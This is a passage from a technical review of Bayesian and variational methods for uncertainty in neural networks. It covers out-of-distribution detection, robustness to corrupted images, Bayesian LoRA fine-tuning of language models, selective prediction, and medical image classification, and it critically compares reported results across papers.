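The true rate may be higher than 17.4%. Shen and colleagues also report a detection error, defined as the probability of a mistake at the same threshold. This probability must lie between the error rates for the two groups. For IVON on Flowers102 those rates are 5% and 17.8%, but the reported detection error is 18.1%, so at least one of the columns doesn't follow its stated definition. If the scores in both groups were Gaussian with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.892 would imply a false-positive rate of about 46%. The AUROC is therefore safer for comparing methods.

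### HMC against purpose-built detectors

If the weakness came from the approximation, a more accurate posterior should make unfamiliar images much easier to detect. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with their HMC samples for CIFAR-10, scoring each image by the confidence in its top class. They compared HMC with a deep ensemble and two methods designed to detect unfamiliar images. ODIN softens the probabilities with a temperature and slightly alters the image before measuring the confidence. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal activations are from those of the nearest training class, relative to the usual spread in each direction.

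| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC beat the ensemble on both collections, so better inference seems to help a little. But on house numbers, HMC ranked 11.9% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, whose images look much like those in CIFAR-10, and HMC matched ODIN there. A better posterior therefore does not close the gap to purpose-built detectors, even with HMC's enormous computation.

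The comparison is not entirely even. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Mahalanobis detector needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to fit the regression that combines its layers. The paper treats the detector's results as an upper bound when those examples come from the same collection as the test images. HMC might have done better if scored by mutual information instead of top-class confidence, which doesn't distinguish unfamiliar images from ambiguous familiar ones. IVON's higher AUROC on SVHN (0.892) doesn't show that it detects unfamiliar images better than the exact posterior, since the two studies used different networks and training procedures.

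Capelli and colleagues' own detector also reads a trained network's activations. It compresses each layer's activations, groups them into clusters, and records which classes usually go with each cluster. It flags an image if its path through these clusters is unusual for the class the network predicts. The method outperformed existing detectors on two image networks, with much less computation. The comparison included the Mahalanobis detector and plain top-class confidence, but no variational network.

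### Why exact inference need not detect unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even a perfect posterior may be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere, and the data come from g within a limited range of inputs. If each observation is three times as likely under g as under h, the odds after 20 observations are about 3.5 billion to one in favour of g. The model is then almost certain that g is correct at every input, including those far outside the range, so its uncertainty can't flag them as unfamiliar even though Bayes' rule was applied correctly.

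Detection by disagreement needs a posterior whose functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which follows from the architecture and the prior over weights. D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, for which exact inference is possible. In a Gaussian process, a kernel k(x, x′) sets the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The RBF kernel depends only on their distance:

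k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2l²) )

where l is a length scale. With a single training point x₁ and noise variance s², the variance that remains at a new input x is

1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + s²)

For l = 1 and s² = 0.01, this variance is 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and nearly the prior value of 1 at a distance of 3. Uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near data, which is what a detector needs. With many training points, the amount subtracted from the prior variance resembles an estimate of how densely the data cover each region.

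In the kernel of a wide ReLU network, the prior variance depends on the magnitude of the input. Without biases, doubling the input to a ReLU network doubles the output whatever the weights, so the standard deviation of the output also doubles. An all-black image always gives an output of zero, with no uncertainty. The network is thus more certain about a dimmed copy of a training image than about the image itself. Biases weaken this dependence on magnitude but don't remove it.

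D'Angelo and Henning confirmed the difference on two-dimensional data. The uncertainty followed the shape of the data with the RBF kernel but not with ReLU networks, either in the exact infinite-width limit or with HMC on networks of moderate width. On data forming two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not very uncertain in the centre or between the rings. In Foong and colleagues' test with two clusters, the exact posterior of a ReLU network did become uncertain in the gap, so the outcome also depends on the data. It depends on the prior on the weights too. Changing only the prior's scale gave the same network very different uncertainty away from the data, although both versions fitted the data well.

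A model that predicts better can also be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data once with an RBF kernel and once with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the squared test error (0.014 against 0.029) and a log evidence about 4 nats higher. But it was confident even far from the data, because every function it allows continues the pattern, so choosing between the two models by test error or evidence would select the worse detector.

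### How far the argument goes

The argument shows that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee detection, but not how well a given network detects unfamiliar inputs in practice. D'Angelo and Henning's results on images are less discouraging than their plots for two-dimensional inputs. They trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 examples to distinguish two MNIST digits, and treated either the other eight digits or clothing images from FashionMNIST as unfamiliar.

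| Kernel | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, l = 5 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, l = 10 | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel did as well as the RBF kernel on digits and slightly better on clothing. D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, so some clothing images are closer to a training digit than some test digits are. The ReLU kernel may also have had an accidental advantage, because its prior assigns more uncertainty to images with larger pixel values, and clothing fills more of the picture than a thin pen stroke does. If so, it would do worse on unfamiliar images that are mostly dark.

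A more general defence is that averaging over weights at least prevents extreme confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig argued in 2020 that being "just a bit" Bayesian fixes the overconfidence of ReLU networks. MacKay's formula shows how this works. Far from the data, the output of a ReLU network changes linearly along any straight line from the origin. With a Gaussian over the weights of the last layer, the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the logit therefore grow in proportion to each other. The confidence of a single network rises towards 1, but the averaged confidence approaches

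σ( μ / (s√(π/8)) )

where σ is again the sigmoid. If μ is 4 when s is 3, this limit is 0.89. So the averaged confidence stays below 1, but it is still high enough to overlap with the confidence of many familiar images.

These results also mean that a higher AUROC on a detection benchmark is no evidence of a closer approximation unless we know how well the exact posterior detects the chosen images. D'Angelo and Henning propose a reverse check, which is to generate inputs for which the model is certain and see whether they resemble the training data. For the ReLU kernel on MNIST, the most certain points in the regions they plotted hardly looked like digits.

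### Accuracy on corrupted images

Setting aside an image that differs from the training images is not always the right response. If a photo of a cat is slightly blurred, a user would usually want the network to recognise the cat. Tests on such images measure accuracy and calibration under a shift in the data, and a method can do well on them without being good at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that deep ensembles and several approximate Bayesian methods coped well with shifted data, and such tests became a common argument for Bayesian networks. Izmailov and colleagues then repeated the test with HMC on CIFAR-10-C, which applies noise, blur and other damage to images at five levels of severity. HMC was the least robust of the five methods, behind SGD, a deep ensemble, the mean-field fit and SGLD. On the most heavily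 pixelated images, HMC was 44% accurate and a single ordinary network was 69% accurate, although HMC was more than five points ahead on undamaged images.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in smaller networks. On MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On the house numbers in SVHN, convolutional networks trained on MNIST were nearly 20 points less accurate with HMC than with ordinary training. The samplers ran for only 100 iterations, but the much longer runs on CIFAR-10 had the same problem.

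### Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Their explanation starts with the corner pixels of MNIST images, which are always black. Their value is zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for such a weight is the same as its prior. Each HMC sample therefore contains random values for these weights, whereas ordinary training with weight decay drives them to zero.

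The random weights do no harm until a corruption brightens the corner pixels. If 100 of these pixels rise to 0.5 and the prior standard deviation is 0.2, the input to every first-layer unit receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.5 × √100 = 1. With ordinary training, the same pixels contribute nothing to that input.

Averaging over samples would cancel this noise in a linear model, but a network's activation function prevents that, because noise in a ReLU unit's input raises its average output. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual samples also had low accuracy. On MNIST with strong noise, a single HMC sample reached about 20%, compared with nearly 60% for a network trained with SGD.

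The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation. For example, if two pixels are always equal, the difference between their weights keeps its prior distribution, and a corruption that makes the pixels unequal lets this random difference affect the output. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved this for fully connected layers and for convolutional layers, where the equation applies to small image patches instead of whole images.

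They tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images in chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation in the training images affected HMC and ordinary training about equally. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt HMC but hardly affected ordinary training. The explanation also fits the results for different types of corruption. Random noise breaks linear relations between pixels and did the most damage, whereas shifting or rotating an image largely preserves those relations and did little damage.

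### Why cruder approximations are more robust

The networks in a deep ensemble all have near-zero weights in the undetermined directions, so the ensemble avoids the problem. SWAG and dropout also stay close to an ordinary solution. A fully optimised mean-field fit, however, should be as vulnerable to bright corners as HMC, because for a weight that never affects the loss, the independent Gaussian that minimises the negative ELBO is the prior itself.

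A mean-field fit usually underestimates the variance of weight combinations that the data leave undetermined. This makes it overconfident about unfamiliar inputs but also keeps its predictions steadier there, which can protect it in practice.

The other is unfinished training. For a weight with no effect on the loss, IVON's curvature estimate is always zero, so h decays from its initial value. With Shen and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 (h₀ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.99999, 200,000 steps), h is 0.068 at the end of training. The weight's standard deviation is then 0.017, while the prior's is 0.32. Noise passing through such weights would be about 18 times weaker than under the exact posterior.

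Good accuracy on corrupted images can therefore come from variances that are far too small. Izmailov and colleagues likewise suspect that the gains of approximate Bayesian methods on these images may be a sign of a poor approximation. The exact posterior fails on these images, which is an argument against the usual priors more than against approximate inference.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that gives the first layer's weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior improved HMC's accuracy on most corruptions and made it competitive with deep ensembles, though HMC still trailed ordinary training on images with altered contrast. Heavy-tailed priors didn't solve the problem. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped with noise but worsened results on some other corruptions.

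A prior that makes the network ignore a new kind of variation could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. On a corrupted image, the random weights that worsen the predictions also make them differ between weight samples, and that disagreement could mark the image as unfamiliar. The prior removes both effects.

### Training a network to be unsure

Another approach is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, does this with a variational network, using a method that also appears in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024). The training loss adds two terms to the negative ELBO. The first penalises differences between confidence and accuracy on the training data. The second applies to unlabelled, unfamiliar inputs and treats each as if it belonged to every class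 at once.

With two classes, this second penalty is the average of −ln p and −ln(1 − p). It is 2.31 for a prediction of 0.99 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, at 0.5, so training pushes predictions on these inputs towards equal probabilities. The ordinary ELBO has no such term. It measures fit only on the training data, so predictions elsewhere depend on the prior and the approximation.

The penalty that makes the network less confident on unfamiliar inputs can also make it too cautious on familiar ones, which worsens its calibration on them. Huang therefore adds a selection step that learns to reject inputs where confidence and accuracy are likely to differ. The experiments use CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and TinyImageNet as the unfamiliar data. Huang reports that the full method gave the best combination of calibration and detection among the methods compared, as long as it could reject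 some of the inputs.

Huang measures detection by the best achievable share of correct decisions when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common:

½ (1 + TV)

where TV is the total variation between the distributions of confidence in the two groups. A TV of 0.6 gives 80% correct decisions. The measure assumes that the user knows both distributions, but in practice the unfamiliar inputs are usually unknown in advance. The same limitation affects the training. The network learns caution from one collection of unfamiliar inputs, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will be as cautious about inputs of a different kind.

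## Fine-tuned language models and applied systems

Most people who train large language models start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small data set for one task. This often makes the model overconfident. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on WinoGrande-S, a set of questions with two possible answers each. The model answered 68.0% of the test questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.308, so its average confidence was about 99%. Its log-loss was 2.75, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving each answer a probability of 50% every time.

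WinoGrande-S has only 640 training questions, and fine-tuning adjusted about 4.5 million parameters, or 7,000 per question. With that many parameters, a model soon answers every training question correctly. After that, the loss can fall only if the logits grow, as in logistic regression with well-separated clusters, and the model also becomes more confident on the test questions. Training repeatedly on the same questions adds to the problem. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, train for 5,000 steps of four questions each, or about 31 passes through WinoGrande-S.

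### Why only a small part of the model is random

The 4.5 million numbers belong to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022 and which is now a standard way to fine-tune. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant. B starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Variational learning on these matrices therefore needs at most a few million variances instead of billions.

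The ELBO gives another reason to keep the number of random weights small. On the 640 WinoGrande-S questions, a model that always assigns 50% to each answer has a total loss of 444 nats, so no fit can reduce the loss by more than that. Giving one weight half the standard deviation of its prior adds at least 0.32 nats to the KL divergence, which comes to about 680,000 nats for 2.1 million random weights. Maximizing the ordinary ELBO would therefore leave almost all of them at the prior. Practical methods avoid this by weakening the KL term, which makes the target a cold posterior.

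### What is random in each design

*BLoB* (2024), short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, gives every entry of A its own Gaussian and keeps B deterministic. It trains the Gaussians much like Bayes by Backprop, with Flipout to reduce gradient noise. Each column of the update BA depends on a different column of A, so its weights are correlated within a column and independent across columns.

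In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) replace AdamW with IVON, which learns a variance for each LoRA weight during training. On Llama-2-7B, this improved accuracy by 2.8% and ECE by 4.6%. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that the approach also outperformed BLoB and a Laplace approximation on the LoRA weights.

ScalaBL, the method of *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), makes only r numbers per matrix random:

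W = W₀ + B diag(s) A, with s = mean + standard deviation × noise

Each column of B and the matching row of A form one component of the update, and s sets each component's strength. A single draw therefore changes all of a component's weights together. With r = 8 and adapters on 65 matrices, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, ScalaBL would need 520 means and 520 standard deviations, about 1,000 extra numbers. BLoB adds 2.1 million. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes both methods as drawing one sample per training step and averaging ten for a prediction.

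DALorRA, a method by Zhang and colleagues, replaces the random strengths with random switches that turn each component on or off with a learned probability. This adds 520 numbers in the same setting. A switch has no gradient, so training uses values between 0 and 1 instead.

Lin and colleagues make both A and B random, using an idea from sparse Gaussian processes, which describe a whole function through its values at a few points. Here a small random matrix U, with 9 × 9 entries in the main tests, determines most of each factor:

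A = T U T′ + noise

T and T′ are learned matrices, and B has the same form with its own U. The entries of U start as independent Gaussians and then pass through a normalising flow, an invertible learned function that can correlate them and change the shape of their distributions. The method adds 0.42 million parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million. Removing the flow lowered accuracy on one task from 81.6% to 79.0% but hardly changed the ECE.

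A variational last layer leaves the adapters fixed and makes only the final classification weights random. Each answer's weight vector has a Gaussian distribution with a full covariance matrix. The logits are then Gaussian too, and training can use a closed-form bound on the loss instead of sampling. Prediction needs one pass through the language model, followed by many draws of the last layer, which take little compute.

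A Bayesian last layer can recognise unfamiliar inputs only if the model gives them different internal features from familiar ones. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, argue that ordinary LoRA updates tend to collapse towards a single direction, which can give different inputs similar features. They therefore write the update as UΛVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns. After training, they replace the last layer's learned covariance with a Laplace approximation around the learned means.

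### The same model and task in two papers

Zhang et al. and Xiang et al. each fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, and also tested it on college chemistry. Training time is relative to ordinary LoRA. The last column gives the number of passes through the language model per answer.

| Paper and method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE | Chemistry log-loss | Chemistry ECE | Training time | Passes |
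|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: ordinary LoRA | 87.9% | 0.61 | 0.098 | 1.91 | 0.325 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Zhang: deep ensemble | 87.4% | 0.45 | 0.082 | 1.40 | 0.189 | one run per member | one per member |
| Zhang: Laplace | 87.9% | 0.94 | 0.089 | 1.27 | 0.145 | – | – |
| Zhang: BLoB | 87.7% | 0.38 | 0.034 | 1.23 | 0.148 | 1.06 | 10 |
| Zhang: DALorRA | 88.2% | 0.36 | 0.031 | 1.25 | 0.146 | 0.65 | 10 |
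| Xiang: ordinary LoRA | 88.3% | 0.49 | 0.083 | 1.75 | 0.287 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Xiang: Laplace | 88.3% | 0.39 | 0.074 | 1.19 | 0.117 | – | – |
| Xiang: BLoB | 87.5% | 0.37 | 0.053 | 1.18 | 0.132 | – | several |
| Xiang: last layer, before Laplace | 88.4% | 0.41 | 0.030 | 1.21 | 0.151 | – | 1 |
| Xiang: last layer, after Laplace | 88.4% | 0.35 | 0.023 | 1.16 | 0.103 | – | 1 |

On OpenBookQA, most of the variational methods lower the ECE by roughly two thirds without losing much accuracy. The exception is BLoB in Xiang and colleagues' tests, where the reduction is only about a third. The table can't be used to rank DALorRA against the last-layer method, because BLoB's ECE differs more between the two papers than the two new methods differ from each other. The differences in accuracy are also within chance variation for a test of 500 questions.

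On chemistry questions, the variational methods' log-loss is only slightly better than the 1.39 a model would score by giving each of the four options 25%, while ordinary LoRA's is much worse. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry test has 100 questions. With 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 on a test that small, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence that one method is better calibrated than another.

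Xiang and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that the variational layer provides most of their method's calibration. As a baseline, they applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of an ordinarily trained model with the same adapters. Before its own Laplace step, the variational layer had a lower ECE than this baseline on four of six tasks, but its log-loss was equal or higher on five. The Laplace step reduced the variational layer's ECE on WinoGrande-M, a larger version of WinoGrande-S, from 0.088 to 0.038. The last-layer method's clearest advantage is that it predicts about ten times faster than BLoB. Xiang and colleagues' version of ScalaBL had a low ECE but much lower accuracy, which suggests underfitting.

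DALorRA's short training time is hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to switching components off, but the switches take values between 0 and 1 during training, so every component is still computed. Skipping some would save little, because the adapters are a tiny part of the model. At prediction time, DALorRA with ten samples was 6.8 times slower than ordinary LoRA.

### Temperature scaling as a baseline

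Neither paper includes temperature scaling, but Lin and colleagues do. The table averages their Llama-2-7B results over six common-sense tasks. The shifted column gives the average log-loss on computer science, engineering, law and health questions after training on OpenBookQA. The times are for WinoGrande-M, relative to ordinary LoRA, and each sampling method uses four samples.

| Method | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE | Shifted log-loss | Training time | Prediction time |
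|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 75.9% | 1.42 | 0.180 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.60 | 0.064 | 1.41 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Laplace | 76.1% | 0.57 | 0.048 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 72.6% | 1.06 | 0.152 | 1.57 | 4.19 | 4.6 |
| BLoB, ten samples for scores | 77.6% | 0.53 | 0.051 | 1.79 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 78.0% | 0.56 | 0.050 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 2.8 |

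Temperature scaling closes most of the gap between ordinary LoRA and the best Bayesian methods. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA lowers ECE by up to 84%, but this is relative to ordinary LoRA on WinoGrande-S. On ARC-C, a set of harder science questions, temperature scaling had a lower ECE (0.046) than Bayesian-LoRA (0.092). Averaged over the six tasks, Bayesian-LoRA and BLoB are about level with the Laplace approximation on ECE. They are about two percentage points more accurate than temperature scaling and have a somewhat lower log-loss.

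On the shifted subjects, Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest log-loss and BLoB does worse than temperature scaling. Part of Bayesian-LoRA's gain may come from label smoothing, a standard remedy for overconfidence that Lin and colleagues use in training. A model with a low ECE can still make serious errors. On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 0.049 but a log-loss of 0.79, which is worse than always predicting 50%, so it probably made a few extremely confident mistakes.

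Papers can report very different results for the same baseline. For the Laplace approximation on OpenBookQA with Llama-2-7B, Lin and colleagues list an ECE of 0.035 and Zhang and colleagues list 0.357. The second model's accuracy was 77.5%, so overconfidence could account for an ECE of at most 0.225. The model must therefore have been far too cautious, probably because its variances were much too large. Comparison with such a poorly set baseline makes a new method look better than it is.

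Ensembles did well on accuracy but not on calibration in these tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues' deep ensemble was the most accurate method on four of six tasks but stayed overconfident. Its members all start from the same pretrained weights and overfit the same few questions. A fairer test would combine the ensemble with temperature scaling, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report one.

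### Answers longer than one letter

In nearly all these tests, the answer is a single letter or word, so the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to that answer. Confidence in a free-form answer can't be measured this way, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

Zhang and colleagues tested short written answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They had models with different sampled switches answer each question and used the share of exactly matching answers as the confidence. DALorRA answered 66.9% correctly and BLoB 64.4%. Confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well for both, with an AUROC of 0.821 for DALorRA and 0.819 for BLoB, and BLoB had the lower ECE. Exact matching works for short answers such as names or dates, but not for paragraphs, because two correct paragraphs rarely use the same words.

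Lin and colleagues also tested Bayesian-LoRA on written-out solutions to mathematics problems, using models with 14 and 30 billion weights. On the smaller model, log-loss was 2.17 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.81 with Laplace and 0.51 with Bayesian-LoRA. Log-loss here measures how well the model predicts the text of a solution, so these results don't show whether the model's uncertainty identifies which of its own long answers are wrong.

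### Declining to answer

One practical use of uncertainty is selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. The usual score is coverage, the share of questions the model can answer while keeping the error rate on those answers within a fixed limit.

Selective prediction is a better test than ECE of what a distribution over weights adds. Good calibration is not enough for selective prediction, since a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Temperature scaling hardly helps either, because it never changes the ranking of questions by confidence when there are two options and changes it only a little when there are more.

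*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* tests variational fine-tuning on questions about photographs. It uses IVON to fine-tune all the weights of each network, not just LoRA adapters, and the network picks one of 3,129 possible answers. The confidence in the chosen answer is its average probability over 64 weight samples, minus the standard deviation of that probability. If two answers both average 0.95 but have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.15, their confidences are 0.94 and 0.80. The table gives coverage for a small and a large network.

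| Network and method | Passes | Accuracy | Coverage at 0.5% error | Coverage at 1% error | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, AdamW | 1 | 69.3% | 5.0% | 10.6% | 36.2% |
| ViLT, ensemble of three | 3 | 69.7% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 37.9% |
| ViLT, Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 69.7% | 10.4% | 16.6% | 38.5% |
| ViLT, IVON | 64 | 69.7% | 13.8% | 19.7% | 39.5% |
| BEiT-3 large, AdamW | 1 | 78.6% | 21.6% | 32.2% | 63.2% |
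| BEiT-3 large, ensemble of three | 3 | 79.5% | 26.5% | 37.0% | 66.3% |
| BEiT-3 large, Monte Carlo dropout | 64 | 78.4% | 25.3% | 34.5% | 63.0% |
| BEiT-3 large, IVON mean weights | 1 | 79.0% | 25.3% | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| BEiT-3 large, IVON | 64 | 78.9% | 28.1% | 37.1% | 64.7% |

IVON helps most when errors must be very rare. On ViLT, it nearly doubles AdamW's coverage at 1% error and clearly beats the ensemble. On the larger network, the ensemble matches IVON at 1% error and beats it at 5%, using three passes per question to IVON's 64. Using only IVON's mean weights on that network gives over half of the gain at 1% error, with no extra computation per answer.

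The mean weights are less dependable on NLVR2, where the network judges whether a statement about a pair of images is true. With BEiT-3 large, coverage at 1% error was 31.1% with the mean weights, 41.1% with AdamW, and 49.2% with 64 samples.

These coverage figures are optimistic because the threshold is chosen using the test answers. The paper also reports a score with a threshold chosen on separate data. This score rewards correct answers, subtracts 100 points for each wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. On BEiT-3 large, IVON scored 23.2, the ensemble 19.8 and AdamW 17.8, so with this large penalty for errors, IVON's advantage does not depend on choosing the threshold after the fact.

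*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* applies IVON to LoRA adapters on a 3-billion-weight model that answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. Its results are averages over all the questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% error | Coverage at 5% error | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 0.157 | 3.8% | 41.8% | 73.8% |
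| IVON, mean weights | 81.0% | 0.112 | 16.6% | 56.2% | 76.6% |
| IVON, eight samples | 81.0% | 0.095 | 19.5% | 58.4% | 77.3% |

Most of the improvement again comes from training rather than sampling. On the largest of the three question sets, AdamW's coverage at 1% error was 1.4% of about 1,600 questions, or 22. With fewer than 100 answers, a single mistake exceeds the 1% limit, so AdamW typically had an error among its two dozen most confident answers. This score is therefore sensitive to a few confident errors, although the study averages ten training runs.

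AdamW is the study's only baseline, so the results don't show whether an ensemble would do as well. The study also sets IVON's λ to 10 million for about 8,100 training questions, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.0008, so the results provide little information about the Bayesian posterior.

### Medical images

A hospital could use selective prediction to send uncertain scans to a specialist. In *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) tested variational networks with independent Gaussian weights on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin-lesion images. They averaged predictions over 80 weight samples and measured uncertainty by predictive entropy.

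Xu and colleagues point out that this entropy doesn't track whether a prediction is correct. On chest X-rays, the plain variational network was 95% accurate, but the entropies of its right and wrong answers overlapped widely. Its AvU, the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain, was only 0.43, so most of its correct predictions must have been uncertain.

Their fix adds a penalty to the negative ELBO. Predictions with the same confidence can differ in entropy, within limits. With three classes and a confidence of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 if one other class gets all the remaining probability and 0.95 if the other two share it equally. The penalty pushes correct predictions above a confidence of 0.9 and towards the lower entropy limit, and wrong predictions below 0.9 and towards the upper limit. After training, a further step applies one temperature to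 confident predictions and another to the rest.

| Task | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with penalty | AvU, plain | AvU, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 95% | 97% | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Retina | 80% | 81% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Skin lesions | 81% | 85% | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The penalty improved accuracy and AvU on all three tasks, but AvU is a weak measure. A system that called every prediction certain would have an AvU equal to its accuracy. Even the improved networks scored below that baseline, with an AvU of 0.90 against an accuracy of 0.97 on chest X-rays, and 0.76 against 0.81 on the retina.

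Other results also call for caution. On chest X-rays, average entropy was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, by 0.26 without the penalty and 0.45 with it. On retinal images, the penalty shrank this gap from 0.51 to 0.46 because it made the network more certain about its mistakes too. Xu and colleagues consider the gap unreliable on such a small data set. They report ECE only for networks trained with the penalty, so its effect on ECE is unknown. Even with the penalty, ECE was high, at 0.086 on retinal images and 0.093 on skin lesions.

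The two temperatures brought the chest X-ray predictions closer to the entropy limits that Xu and colleagues targeted, but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.006 to 0.010, while ordinary temperature scaling lowered it to 0.004. On skin lesions, the two temperatures reduced the ECE from 0.093 to 0.075.

Xu and colleagues also tested the chest network on 8,500 X-rays showing conditions it had never seen, such as a collapsed lung. Entropy detected them with an AUROC of 0.711 after training with the penalty and 0.745 after the two temperatures were applied. The best detector based on the network's internal features reached 0.650. The healthy X-rays in the training data came from the same public collection as these unfamiliar ones, while the pneumonia and COVID-19 images came from other collections. A network that had learned to recognise an image's source would therefore tend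 to classify the unfamiliar X-rays as healthy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such effects, and they don't present the 97% accuracy as a measure of diagnostic performance.

All three medical tests used stored images and a single random seed, and the retina test set has only 367 images. No doctor saw the uncertainty scores, so the study doesn't show whether the scores would improve referrals or reduce missed diagnoses. The language, photograph and audio studies used fixed question sets and had no users who could act on a model's refusal to answer.
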